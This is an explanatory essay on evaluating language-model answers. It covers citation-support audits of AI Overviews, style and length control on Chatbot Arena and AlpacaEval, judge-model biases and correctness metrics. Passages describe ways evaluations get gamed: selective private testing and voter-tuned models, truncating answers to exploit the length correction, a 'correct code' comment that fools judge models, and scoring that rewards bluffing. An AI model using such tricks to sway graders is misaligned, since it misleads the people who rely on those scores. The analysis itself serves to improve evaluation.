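The type of source was hardly more informative. Overviews scored slightly higher when more of their cited pages came from medical institutions or named a qualified author or reviewer, and told readers to consult their doctor (a correlation of 0.10). They scored slightly lower when the pages did better on a transparency checklist covering items such as dates, references and funding disclosure (−0.05). Agnoli and colleagues suggest that health blogs often meet those requirements whether or not their advice is sound.

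### Why another audit found far fewer unsupported claims

Another audit of AI Overviews, from May 2026, makes them look much more reliable. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked 98,020 claims and found that only 11.0% lacked support. 7.0% of the claims didn't appear in the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted them, and 1.4% had cited pages that disagreed with each other. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

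The two audits differed in almost every choice that affects the result.

| | Agnoli and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Health questions, 44 words on average | Trending searches, about half on sports |
| Unit checked | A paragraph or bullet point | A single fact |
| Pages compared | Those cited for that statement | All those cited in the overview |
| Checker | HallOumi, a small specialized model | Grok 4.1, a general language model |
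| Unsupported | About 43% (corrected) | 11.0% |

Differences in the questions probably explain part of the gap. A page that names an Oscar winner is easier to find than one that supports advice tailored to a patient's situation. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, more than for any other topic, so health as a topic doesn't explain the gap by itself. But those claims came from only 74 overviews, and the trending searches that prompted them were probably simpler than HealthBench's questions.

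Oumi, the company that makes HallOumi, found that sources supported 67% of the statements in AI Overviews, according to Agnoli and colleagues. Their own uncorrected figure was 20 points lower, which gives some idea of how much the questions and other details matter when the checker stays the same.

How an evaluator divides an answer into claims can matter just as much. Suppose the cited pages have an 89% chance of supporting each fact, and each sentence contains five facts. If the facts were independent, the pages would fully support only 56% (0.89⁵) of the sentences. The same answer would have a failure rate of 11% counted by facts and 44% counted by sentences. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes the difference smaller. Larger units can also hide errors. The health audit accepted a paragraph if the pages supported at least half of its factual sentences, so a two-sentence paragraph with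 one unsupported sentence passed.

The choice of pages also made a lower failure rate more likely in the May audit. If the link beside a fact led to the first page an overview cited, but the fact appeared only on the third, Xu and colleagues counted it as supported, whereas Agnoli and colleagues would not have. Checking all the cited pages shows whether the overview stayed within its sources, while checking only the linked page shows whether a reader who clicks will find the evidence.

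The checkers had different weaknesses too. HallOumi processed long pages in separate pieces, so it could miss support spread over two passages, and even after correction its result depends on a small human sample. Grok was given the full text of all the pages, but Xu and colleagues also accepted claims that the pages supported only in a general way. Two people reviewed 100 of Grok's decisions and disagreed with two, both of which had overrated the support.

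The 11.0% may nevertheless be too high, because the researchers didn't collect pages from social media and video sites, which overviews often cite. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the failure rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also counted as failures only because the pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

So neither percentage is the error rate of AI Overviews. The health audit is more relevant to someone who has a complicated medical question and wants to click on a link and find the evidence, while the May audit is more relevant to someone looking up a fact from the news.

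### Do people reward good citations?

Voters on general websites seem to reward citations whether or not the citations support the claims. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 preference votes on answers from models that could search the web. They added citations to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes, as LMSYS had done with length, and found a coefficient of 0.209 for the number of citations.

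For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model judge whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. Between equally strong models, an answer with one standard deviation more supporting citations would win about 57% of the time, and so would one with the same increase in irrelevant citations (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

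Irrelevant citations may not win votes by themselves. An answer that makes many claims has more chances to include both supporting and irrelevant citations, and voters may have liked the extra content. But if voters had opened the links and cared about what they found, irrelevant citations should have done noticeably worse than supporting ones.

Researchers judging answers about scientific literature did take into account whether citations were supporting. In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 102 researchers with published papers cast most or all of about 20,000 votes. Voters tended to favor answers with supporting citations (coefficient 0.155) and reject those with irrelevant or contradicting ones (−0.154). The number of citations hardly mattered (0.039).

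Expertise is a natural explanation, since a researcher may know what a cited paper found without opening it. The voters had also received an hour of training, and both models in a comparison worked from the same 30 passages, which may have made differences in how the models used their sources easier to notice. Zhao and colleagues grouped irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, so their negative coefficient isn't directly comparable with the 0.27 for irrelevant citations alone.

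In August 2026, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and separated the number of citations from their variety. It measured variety by entropy, which is high when citations are spread evenly over many sources. An answer that cites four papers once each has an entropy of 2 bits, while an answer that cites one paper three times and another once has an entropy of 0.81 bits.

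With length and the amount of unique content held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in citation variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Adding a citation without adding variety usually means citing the same papers again, so the researchers may have been reacting against repetition rather than thorough sourcing.

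The same pattern was stronger in ResearchQA, a smaller set of 169 comparisons. More variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, and more citations lowered it by 6.5 points. Mismatches, such as a numbered citation with no entry in the reference list, lowered it by 10.1 points. A reader can spot a mismatch without opening any source, so this finding shows attention to the references but not necessarily to the evidence.

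The same paper altered the reference lists of ResearchQA answers and showed them to four judge models, which penalized some faults much more than others. Wrong dates or scrambled titles made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer an answer. Swapping the links, so that titles led to the wrong pages, made them only 2 to 4 points less likely to prefer it. The judges couldn't open the links, so they gave the smallest penalty to the fault that would matter most to a reader who clicked.

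### How citations affect trust

An experiment can separate the effect of a citation from the effect of the text around it, which votes can't do. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (AAAI 2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to at most three sentences. Participants saw no citations, one or five, and rated how much they trusted each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw links that a search engine had found for their answer, and others saw links chosen at random from other people's questions.

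Random citations increased trust, though less than valid ones did. The random citations linked to pages about someone else's question, which can't be evidence for the answer, so part of the added trust came from the mere presence of a citation. Five citations increased trust no more than one did.

Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. The study counted holding the mouse over a citation, which displayed the web address, as a check, so participants must have read the cited pages even less often. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked the answers they already doubted. When participants checked a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as people who had seen no citation, so a quick look may be enough to remove the unearned trust that random citations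 add.

### What a citation is good for

A citation makes a claim easier to check, because a reader who doubts the claim can open a page and look for a particular sentence instead of searching for evidence and deciding which pages are relevant. This saves time even when the citation is bad, because a reader who finds that the page doesn't support the claim has a good reason not to rely on the claim yet.

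Readers can check just the claim that would change what they do, by opening its link and looking for the passage that supports it. If the passage isn't there, the claim may still be true, but it needs another source. If it is there, readers still need to judge whether the page is a good authority on the subject. For medical, legal or financial decisions, it also helps to check a source the assistant didn't choose, because the cited pages may leave out the same things as the answer.

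Evaluators should report citation recall as well as precision, and state how they divided answers into claims and which pages they checked those claims against. They should check a sample of the automated decisions by hand and correct the total for the errors they find. They should also score correctness and completeness separately, because the health audit found that a support rate could not substitute for either.

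The long answer about freezing eggs had two links, and counting them would have raised its score. A reader who opened one would probably have learned that eggs have to be taken out of their shells before freezing.

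## Correcting preference votes and judge models for style

Someone who ranks models from thousands of votes can estimate how much style influenced the votes, since they can't ask each voter whether the winning answer was better or only looked better. They can then rank the models as if their answers had been equally long and equally formatted. Evaluators who use judge models can make the same correction, and they can also change the answers or the instructions before the judge sees them.

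### How Chatbot Arena adjusts its ranking

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjusted the ranking on Chatbot Arena, the voting website now called Arena, by adding measures of style to its Bradley–Terry model. They included length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

The regression can separate a model's strength from its style because its style varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose model A usually writes more than model B, but sometimes writes about the same amount. If A wins less often when the lengths are similar, the regression attributes part of A's usual advantage to length.

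Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer. A 60% chance corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. Subtracting Chatbot Arena's length coefficient of 0.25 leaves 0.16, so A would win only about 54% of the time at equal length. On the Elo scale that leaderboards usually display, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, 0.25 equals about 43 points.

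The effect of style is large enough to reorder a close ranking. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length affected votes much more than headers, lists or bold text did.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking, based on votes that people cast during ordinary chatbot conversations. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. After adjustments for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat moved up from second to first.

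Some of the differences in formatting had little to do with the models' abilities. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini didn't consistently use Markdown when Scale AI called them through OpenAI's API, so their answers looked plain beside the others. Adjusting for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. The correction is easy to defend in this case because a developer could have fixed the problem with one line of instructions.

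### How much length matters on different websites

Zhao and colleagues compared the length coefficient from SciArena, where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, with the coefficients from three websites for general users. The last column shows how often the longer answer would win if the models were equally strong and the answers differed in length by one standard deviation.

| Website | Length coefficient | Longer answer wins |
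|---|---|---|
| SciArena | 0.14 | 54% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.25 | 56% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 0.27 | 57% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 0.33 | 58% |

Zhao and colleagues take SciArena's low length coefficient as a sign that its votes are more reliable. Researchers may well be better at recognizing padding in their own field. But the coefficient measures the effect of one standard deviation in length, which isn't the same number of words on every website. If SciArena's answers differ less in length, its coefficient would be lower even if researchers reacted to each extra word just as other people do.

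The high figure for Search Arena doesn't necessarily mean that voters judged poorly either, because someone who asks an assistant to search the web may want several findings. Miroyan and colleagues, who ran Search Arena, treat the winning answer as the one that suited the user better, which may not be the correct one.

### Adding tone and emojis

Arena later extended its adjustment to emojis and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the tone of the chatbot's messages in each conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them as a joke. With the new adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

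Tone is harder to interpret than length. A warm reply may serve an upset user better, or it may be flattery, and either could be labeled "very positive". Arena acknowledges that tone might also correlate with real differences in quality, which the regression can't rule out.

### Llama 4 Maverick and selection for votes

Developers who pick a model for its votes can end up advertising a score that doesn't belong to the model they release. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high Chatbot Arena score from an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which differed from the one people could download. Meta had described the entry as an experimental chat version, but Chatbot Arena's organizers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters.

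*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that this entry was one of many, and identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested on Chatbot Arena in the month or so before the release. Chatbot Arena let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 identical versions each get a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes would gradually correct this error, but they wouldn't correct for style. If a version wins because it is more enthusiastic and uses more emojis, it will keep winning after the release.

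Developers also differed in how much they could learn from Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the website's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. In an experiment, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from the website's prompts. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from style, because the model could also have learned what kinds of help people ask for.

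The researchers disclose that many of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They recommended that Chatbot Arena publish every score and limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. The organizers disputed the paper, saying it wasn't unfair if some developers chose to submit more models than others, and that it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that nobody else could test.

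Style control only partly protects against this kind of selection. A developer who tests 27 versions can pick the winner without knowing why it won, and the reason may be a feature that style control doesn't measure. Chatbot Arena's first adjustment covered length and formatting but not the emojis and tone that helped the experimental version of Maverick.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Evaluators can correct a judge model's verdicts in a similar way. The best-known example is a 2024 correction to AlpacaEval, a benchmark that many developers used at the time. GPT-4 Turbo compared a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The score was the model's win rate against the baseline, and developers could raise it by making their models write more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked what the win rate would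 be if both models' answers were the same length.

They began by fitting this model to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(*m* + φ × tanh(*d*) + *i*).

Here *m* is the model's general advantage over the baseline, *i* accounts for how hard the instruction is, and *d* is the length difference in standard deviations. The function tanh flattens out as *d* grows, so going from 100 extra words to 200 matters more than going from 1,000 to 1,100. This method estimates the effect of length, φ, separately for each model, whereas Chatbot Arena estimates one effect for all models together.

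The researchers then set *d* to zero for every instruction, recalculated the chance of winning and averaged the results. Suppose *m* is −0.4, φ is 1 and *i* is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the model's chance of winning is σ(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. At equal length, only *m* is left, and the chance falls to σ(−0.4), or 40%.

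A developer could try to exploit this correction by truncating a model's weak answers. The bad results would then coincide with short answers, and the regression would attribute them to length instead of to the model. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and only the remainder to length.

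The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when the model was told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote fairly short answers, rose 20 places in the ranking.

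The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena's, with a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94. But the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and Chatbot Arena didn't yet adjust for style, so its ranking favored long answers. The higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had favored long answers more than human voters did, but it doesn't show that the voters gave length the right weight.

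### Why audits of judge models disagree

Newer judge models may not have the same biases. Four audits seem to disagree about this, though each defined bias differently. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdicts in 21 judges, while *Judging the Judges* found that only some judges preferred longer answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that padding affected all five 2026 language models tested as judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that longer summaries usually won.

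| Audit | What the judges compared | Measure of length bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Ordinary answers from several models | Correlation between length difference and verdict | Below 0.011 for all 21 judges |
| *Judging the Judges* | An answer and a padded version of it | Share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer, minus share where it chose the shorter | −0.12 to +0.44 |
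| Lukassen and colleagues | A better and a worse answer, before and after padding the better one | Verdicts that changed per 100, minus those that changed when the same prompt was sent twice | 10 to 19 |
| Zarei and colleagues | Summaries by different models | Share of decided pairs that the longer summary won | 74%, or 57% with a length limit |

The correlations that Norman and colleagues report are surprisingly small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.02 in size even if length had no effect, yet all 21 were below 0.011. This is less of a coincidence than it would be for 21 separate experiments, because the judges read the same answers. Still, such small values raise the possibility that the two orders in which each pair appeared partly canceled out in the calculation. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that length bias is gone,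 because they used only one set of instructions.

*Judging the Judges* used pairs of answers in which the longer answer's extra text was supposed to add no facts, so an unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers, at −0.12. The last two scores are hard to tell apart with only 50 pairs.

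The 2026 judges reacted to padding in the opposite way to the Llama and Gemini models. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, the judges chose it less often. When they padded the worse answer, at most 3 verdicts in 100 changed beyond chance. An audit that padded only worse answers, as is common, would have missed the effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge tested on the same prompts, rewarded padding.

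The 2026 judges may not have been biased at all. Both answers in each pair were supposed to be correct and complete, and the better one was better mainly because it was clearer. Padding it with repetition made it less clear, so a careful human might also have changed their mind.

Zarei and colleagues studied four models' summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. Extra words in a summary can carry extra facts, so a preference for longer summaries isn't necessarily a preference for padding. The winning summaries were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The results of the four audits are therefore easier to reconcile than they look, since recent judges may have stopped rewarding repetition while still preferring text that contains more information.

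### Formatting, tone and order

*Judging the Judges* found a larger effect for formatting than for length. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for Markdown over plain prose with the same content was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. The small comparison with human readers suggests that most of these preferences are much stronger than gains in readability would justify.

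GPT-4 Turbo, an older judge, had similar preferences. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took answers containing a particular feature, removed it and asked the model to compare the two versions. The version with bold text won 89.5% of the time, the one with links 87.25%, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with lists 75.75%, counting ties as half a win. Human voters in existing data also favored bold text and lists, but less strongly, and the researchers found no similar preference among them for links or emojis.

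Such preferences spread easily to other models. Zhang and colleagues removed all answers with lists from a dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. The model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. When they added examples favoring lists, equal to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%.

Tone had the largest effect on the 2026 judges. Rewriting one of the answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful changed 29 to 38 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, almost always because the judge rejected the better answer when it had an emotional tone. Voters on Chatbot Arena, by contrast, tended to reward emotion. The two results aren't directly comparable, because three of the four tones were unpleasant and the questions were about mathematics and science. But they are a reason not to correct a judge model with coefficients estimated from human votes.

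The audits also found very different effects of answer order. Swapping the two answers changed only 1% to 6% of the 2026 judges' verdicts beyond chance, but Zarei and colleagues found that 24% to 53% of verdicts flipped when the summaries were equally long. Their judges were older or smaller. They also had to choose between nearly identical summaries, and with so little to distinguish them, most judges tended to pick the one next to the article in the prompt. Order is probably a serious problem only when the answers are close in quality, as they often are at the top of a ranking.

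### Does controlling for length remove real quality?

The main objection to these corrections is that an answer may be longer because it contains more of what the user needs. Suppose voters ignore style and choose the answer that makes more useful points. Each point takes 50 words, and neither model pads. Model A makes six points and model B makes four, so A wins and its answers are 100 words longer. Because length predicts these votes perfectly, a regression could credit A's wins to length and rank the models as equals. That ranking would mislead someone who wants a full account, though it would suit someone who has room for only 200 words.

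Judge models recognize this kind of useful length. *Judging the Judges* included 25 pairs that each matched a complete answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The five judges correctly chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. If pairs like these were common in a benchmark, a correction for length would treat correct choices as bias.

Scale AI adjusted its ranking for loading time. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to appear, and Scale AI suggests that they may have taken the wait as a sign of careful work. But some models are slow because they reason before answering, and reasoning helped Claude models on the harder prompts. Adjusting for the wait can therefore remove credit that a model earned by reasoning. The reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh with this adjustment alone, but was third with all the adjustments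 together.

Comparing a judge model with human experts can help show how much of its preference for a style is excessive. In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) had ChatGPT score the quality of published research from titles and abstracts. For 500 papers in clinical medicine, the number of words per sentence had a correlation of 0.31 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.15 with those of one of the researchers, an experienced evaluator. If longer sentences were only a sign of better research, the two correlations should have been closer.

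The gap may have other causes, though. ChatGPT's scores were averages over many attempts, which reduces noise and raises correlations. The model was also given only the title and abstract, so the abstract's style could have had more influence on its scores.

The objection is correct that a style-controlled ranking isn't a ranking by quality, but neither is the raw ranking, which gives full credit for padding, formatting and cheerfulness. A leaderboard can publish both. If a model has about the same rank in each, the counted style features aren't an important reason for its position. If it drops ten places with style control, someone should read a sample of its answers and check whether the extra text contains anything correct and useful.

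### Choosing a correction

Statistical adjustment is the only one of these methods that works on votes already cast. It costs little to run, and anyone with the data can repeat it with different features. But it relies on whatever style differences the answers happened to have, so it can't separate useful length from padding.

Matching the lengths of the answers in advance avoids some of the guesswork, because the judge never sees a large difference in length. Asking for a certain length isn't enough. When Zarei and colleagues told four models to write summaries one tenth as long as the article, between 7% and 60% of the first drafts came within 10% of the target, depending on the model. They used a program to count the words and sent each draft back until its length was acceptable, which worked for all but 4 of the 800 summaries.

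A length limit suits summaries, where choosing what to leave out is part of the task. For open questions, it has the same drawback as statistical adjustment, because a model that could give a fuller answer has to leave something out.

Rewriting works best for formatting. An evaluator can strip bold text and headings from both answers before a judge sees them, without changing the claims. *Judging the Judges* recommends making the formatting uniform. This is a poor idea when the user asked for a table or when the layout affects the meaning, as in computer code. Rewriting answers to change their length is riskier, because it can easily change the content too.

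Telling the judge to ignore style is the easiest correction and the least reliable. Lukassen and colleagues instructed judges not to let the length of the answers influence them, but the judges still reacted to padding. In *Judging the Judges*, asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. None of the methods tested in that paper reduced length bias in every judge.

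A judge model can agree with people more often and still be biased. The same paper combined step-by-step reasoning with a list of criteria and showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its preference for Markdown also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73.

Showing each pair in both orders is a sensible precaution when answers are close. Zarei and colleagues also let judges declare a tie and had them assess each criterion separately, which together reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. When the two verdicts conflict, the usual rule is to record a tie. But on a test where one answer was always clearly better, this rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%, because many of the discarded verdicts had been correct.

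Judging answers in both orders is getting cheaper. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. At the median, they cost one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models. Swapping the order of the answers changed 8% to 24% of their verdicts, but averaging the probabilities from both orders removes this effect. Two calls to a typed decision model still cost far less than one call to a language model.

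Before relying on any judge, an evaluator can test it on a few dozen pairs of answers from their own task. They should pad the better answer in some pairs, pad the worse answer in others, and cut useful content in the rest. A good judge will still choose the better answer when the padding is harmless, and will penalize answers that lack important content.

Sometimes testing an answer directly is better than improving the judge. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked judge models whether programs were correct. GPT-4o identified 63.1% of the faulty Python programs, but only 51.0% after the researchers added the comment "correct code" at the top. Asking judges to write test cases before deciding didn't solve the problem. Running the programs on those test cases would have been more informative, because a comment doesn't affect what a program does.

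## Measuring whether an answer is correct

Evaluators can avoid many of the problems that style causes by checking an answer against something outside it. They can compare a short factual answer with a reference answer, run tests on a program, check the claims in a long text against evidence, and compare medical advice with a doctor's list of what it should include. These checks are better evidence of correctness than an overall judgment, but they also have errors, some of them large.

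### Short facts

Word overlap can penalize a correct answer for its length, so newer tests give a judge model the question, a reference answer and the answer being graded, and have it decide whether the two answers agree. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona et al., 2025) uses this method for 1,000 obscure questions, such as how many games Matija Radović played for a college basketball team in 2017–18.

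The grader sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. It is instructed to ignore hedging and any extra information that doesn't contradict the reference answer, so a longer answer gains nothing. If the reference is "Paris", "I think it's Paris" is graded correct and "I think it's Lyon" incorrect. An answer that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted, so a model can't earn credit by naming every possibility.

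Because the grader ignores extra information, it will accept an answer that gives the right birth date and then invents a career. The test also measures only what a model remembers. With web search, models get nearly everything right.

A score on such a test doesn't show how often a model is wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers picked hard questions on purpose. When they chose between similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. This may be unfair to the models used for picking. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.5 points higher. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a newer set of factuality tests, takes its short questions from subjects that many users have shown interest in, but it also keeps only those that are difficult for models.

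### Making guesses costly

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a model should always guess, because even a 1% chance of a point is better than none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such scoring encourages models to bluff. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

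They propose putting a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −*t*/(1 − *t*). A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with 60% confidence expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. With 80% confidence it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer.

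The penalty can change which model looks best. The table applies it to four models' published results on SimpleQA Verified, per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 7.2 | −80.2 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | −28.2 | −153.4 |
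| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 2.9 | −29.7 |

GPT-4o got more questions right than Claude Opus 4 but almost four times as many wrong. GPT-4o leads by 34.9 to 28.3 on the benchmark's main score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. With a penalty of one point per mistake, Claude Opus 4 leads by 31 points. At *t* = 0.75, Claude Opus 4 scores higher than the other three models, but a model that declined every question would score higher than all four.

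The instructions to these models didn't mention the penalty, and the models might have declined more questions if they had. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the instructions. Evaluators could then vary it and see whether a model answers fewer questions as the penalty for mistakes rises. No single threshold is correct for every use, since a wrong answer in a pub quiz does much less harm than a wrong drug dose. The rule also covers only the choice between answering and declining, so "probably Canberra" scores the same as "Canberra".

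### Code and mathematics

Running a program shows what it does, even if its comments are wrong, but only for the inputs tested. Suppose a model has to write a program that finds the largest number in a list. The program starts with zero as the largest number so far and replaces it whenever it finds a bigger one. This works for every list that contains a positive number, but for −5, −2 and −9 it returns zero instead of −2. The program will still pass if no test uses a list of only negative numbers.

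A benchmark's tests can accept incorrect answers. SWE-bench is a benchmark in which models repair real software. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes how a project called UTBoost added tests to it and found incorrect repairs that the original tests had accepted. Tests also miss anything they weren't written to check, such as whether the code is readable, and a project's maintainers may reject a change that passes.

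A proof checker such as Lean is stricter. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved, so a confident tone or extra length can't help. However, the translation of the original problem into the formal language can still be wrong. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, because the natural numbers don't include negative ones. Someone who forgets this can write down a different theorem from the one they intended, and a valid proof of it won't solve the original problem. A person therefore still has to read the statement of the theorem, though not the proof.

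Most mathematics and science benchmarks check only the final answer, so a model can earn credit despite faulty reasoning. It can also lose credit for writing the right answer in an unexpected form. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PHYBench, a physics test that scores an expression by how much editing would turn it into the reference answer. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and got zero, although this equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

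### Long answers, claim by claim

A biography can be right about a birthplace and wrong about a career, so researchers split long answers into claims and check each one rather than judge the whole answer correct or incorrect. FActScore, from 2023, did this for biographies. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extended the method to other subjects. It rewrites vague claims so that they make sense alone, and discards those irrelevant to the question.

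An answer's precision is the share of its claims that the evidence supports. A model can raise its precision by writing less. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of training models to be more factual. The model trained with one of them, FAITH, had the highest precision, 37.4%, but its biographies contained only 0.6 claims on average. The model without this training had a precision of 35.1% and made about 28 claims per biography.

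Checking whether an answer contains any error also favors short answers. If each claim has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 40 claims has a 33% chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses this measure on conversations in which users had reported a factual error, but it is hard to judge how much answer length affects the results. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the system card gives barely any details of OpenAI's internal hallucination test, not even the number of items.

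To give credit for coverage, Wei and colleagues needed a measure of recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, it is usually impossible to list everything that an ideal long answer should contain. They therefore chose a number, *K*, of correct claims that a user would want. If an answer makes *T* claims and *S* are supported, then

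precision = *S*/*T*,

recall = *S*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1,

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose one answer contains 10 claims, all correct, and another contains 40, of which 32 are correct. At *K* = 32, the short answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 10/32, so its F1@K is 0.48. The long answer has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, so its F1@K is 0.89. At *K* = 10, both have a recall of 1, and the short answer scores higher because its precision is higher.

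| *K* | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 13 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.48 | 0.89 |

The choice of *K* therefore determines how much the score rewards length. Someone who wants a quick introduction might choose 10, and someone preparing an interview might choose 32. The choice is especially important because precision tends to fall as answers get longer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* found that this happens mainly because models run out of facts they know, rather than because one error leads to another.

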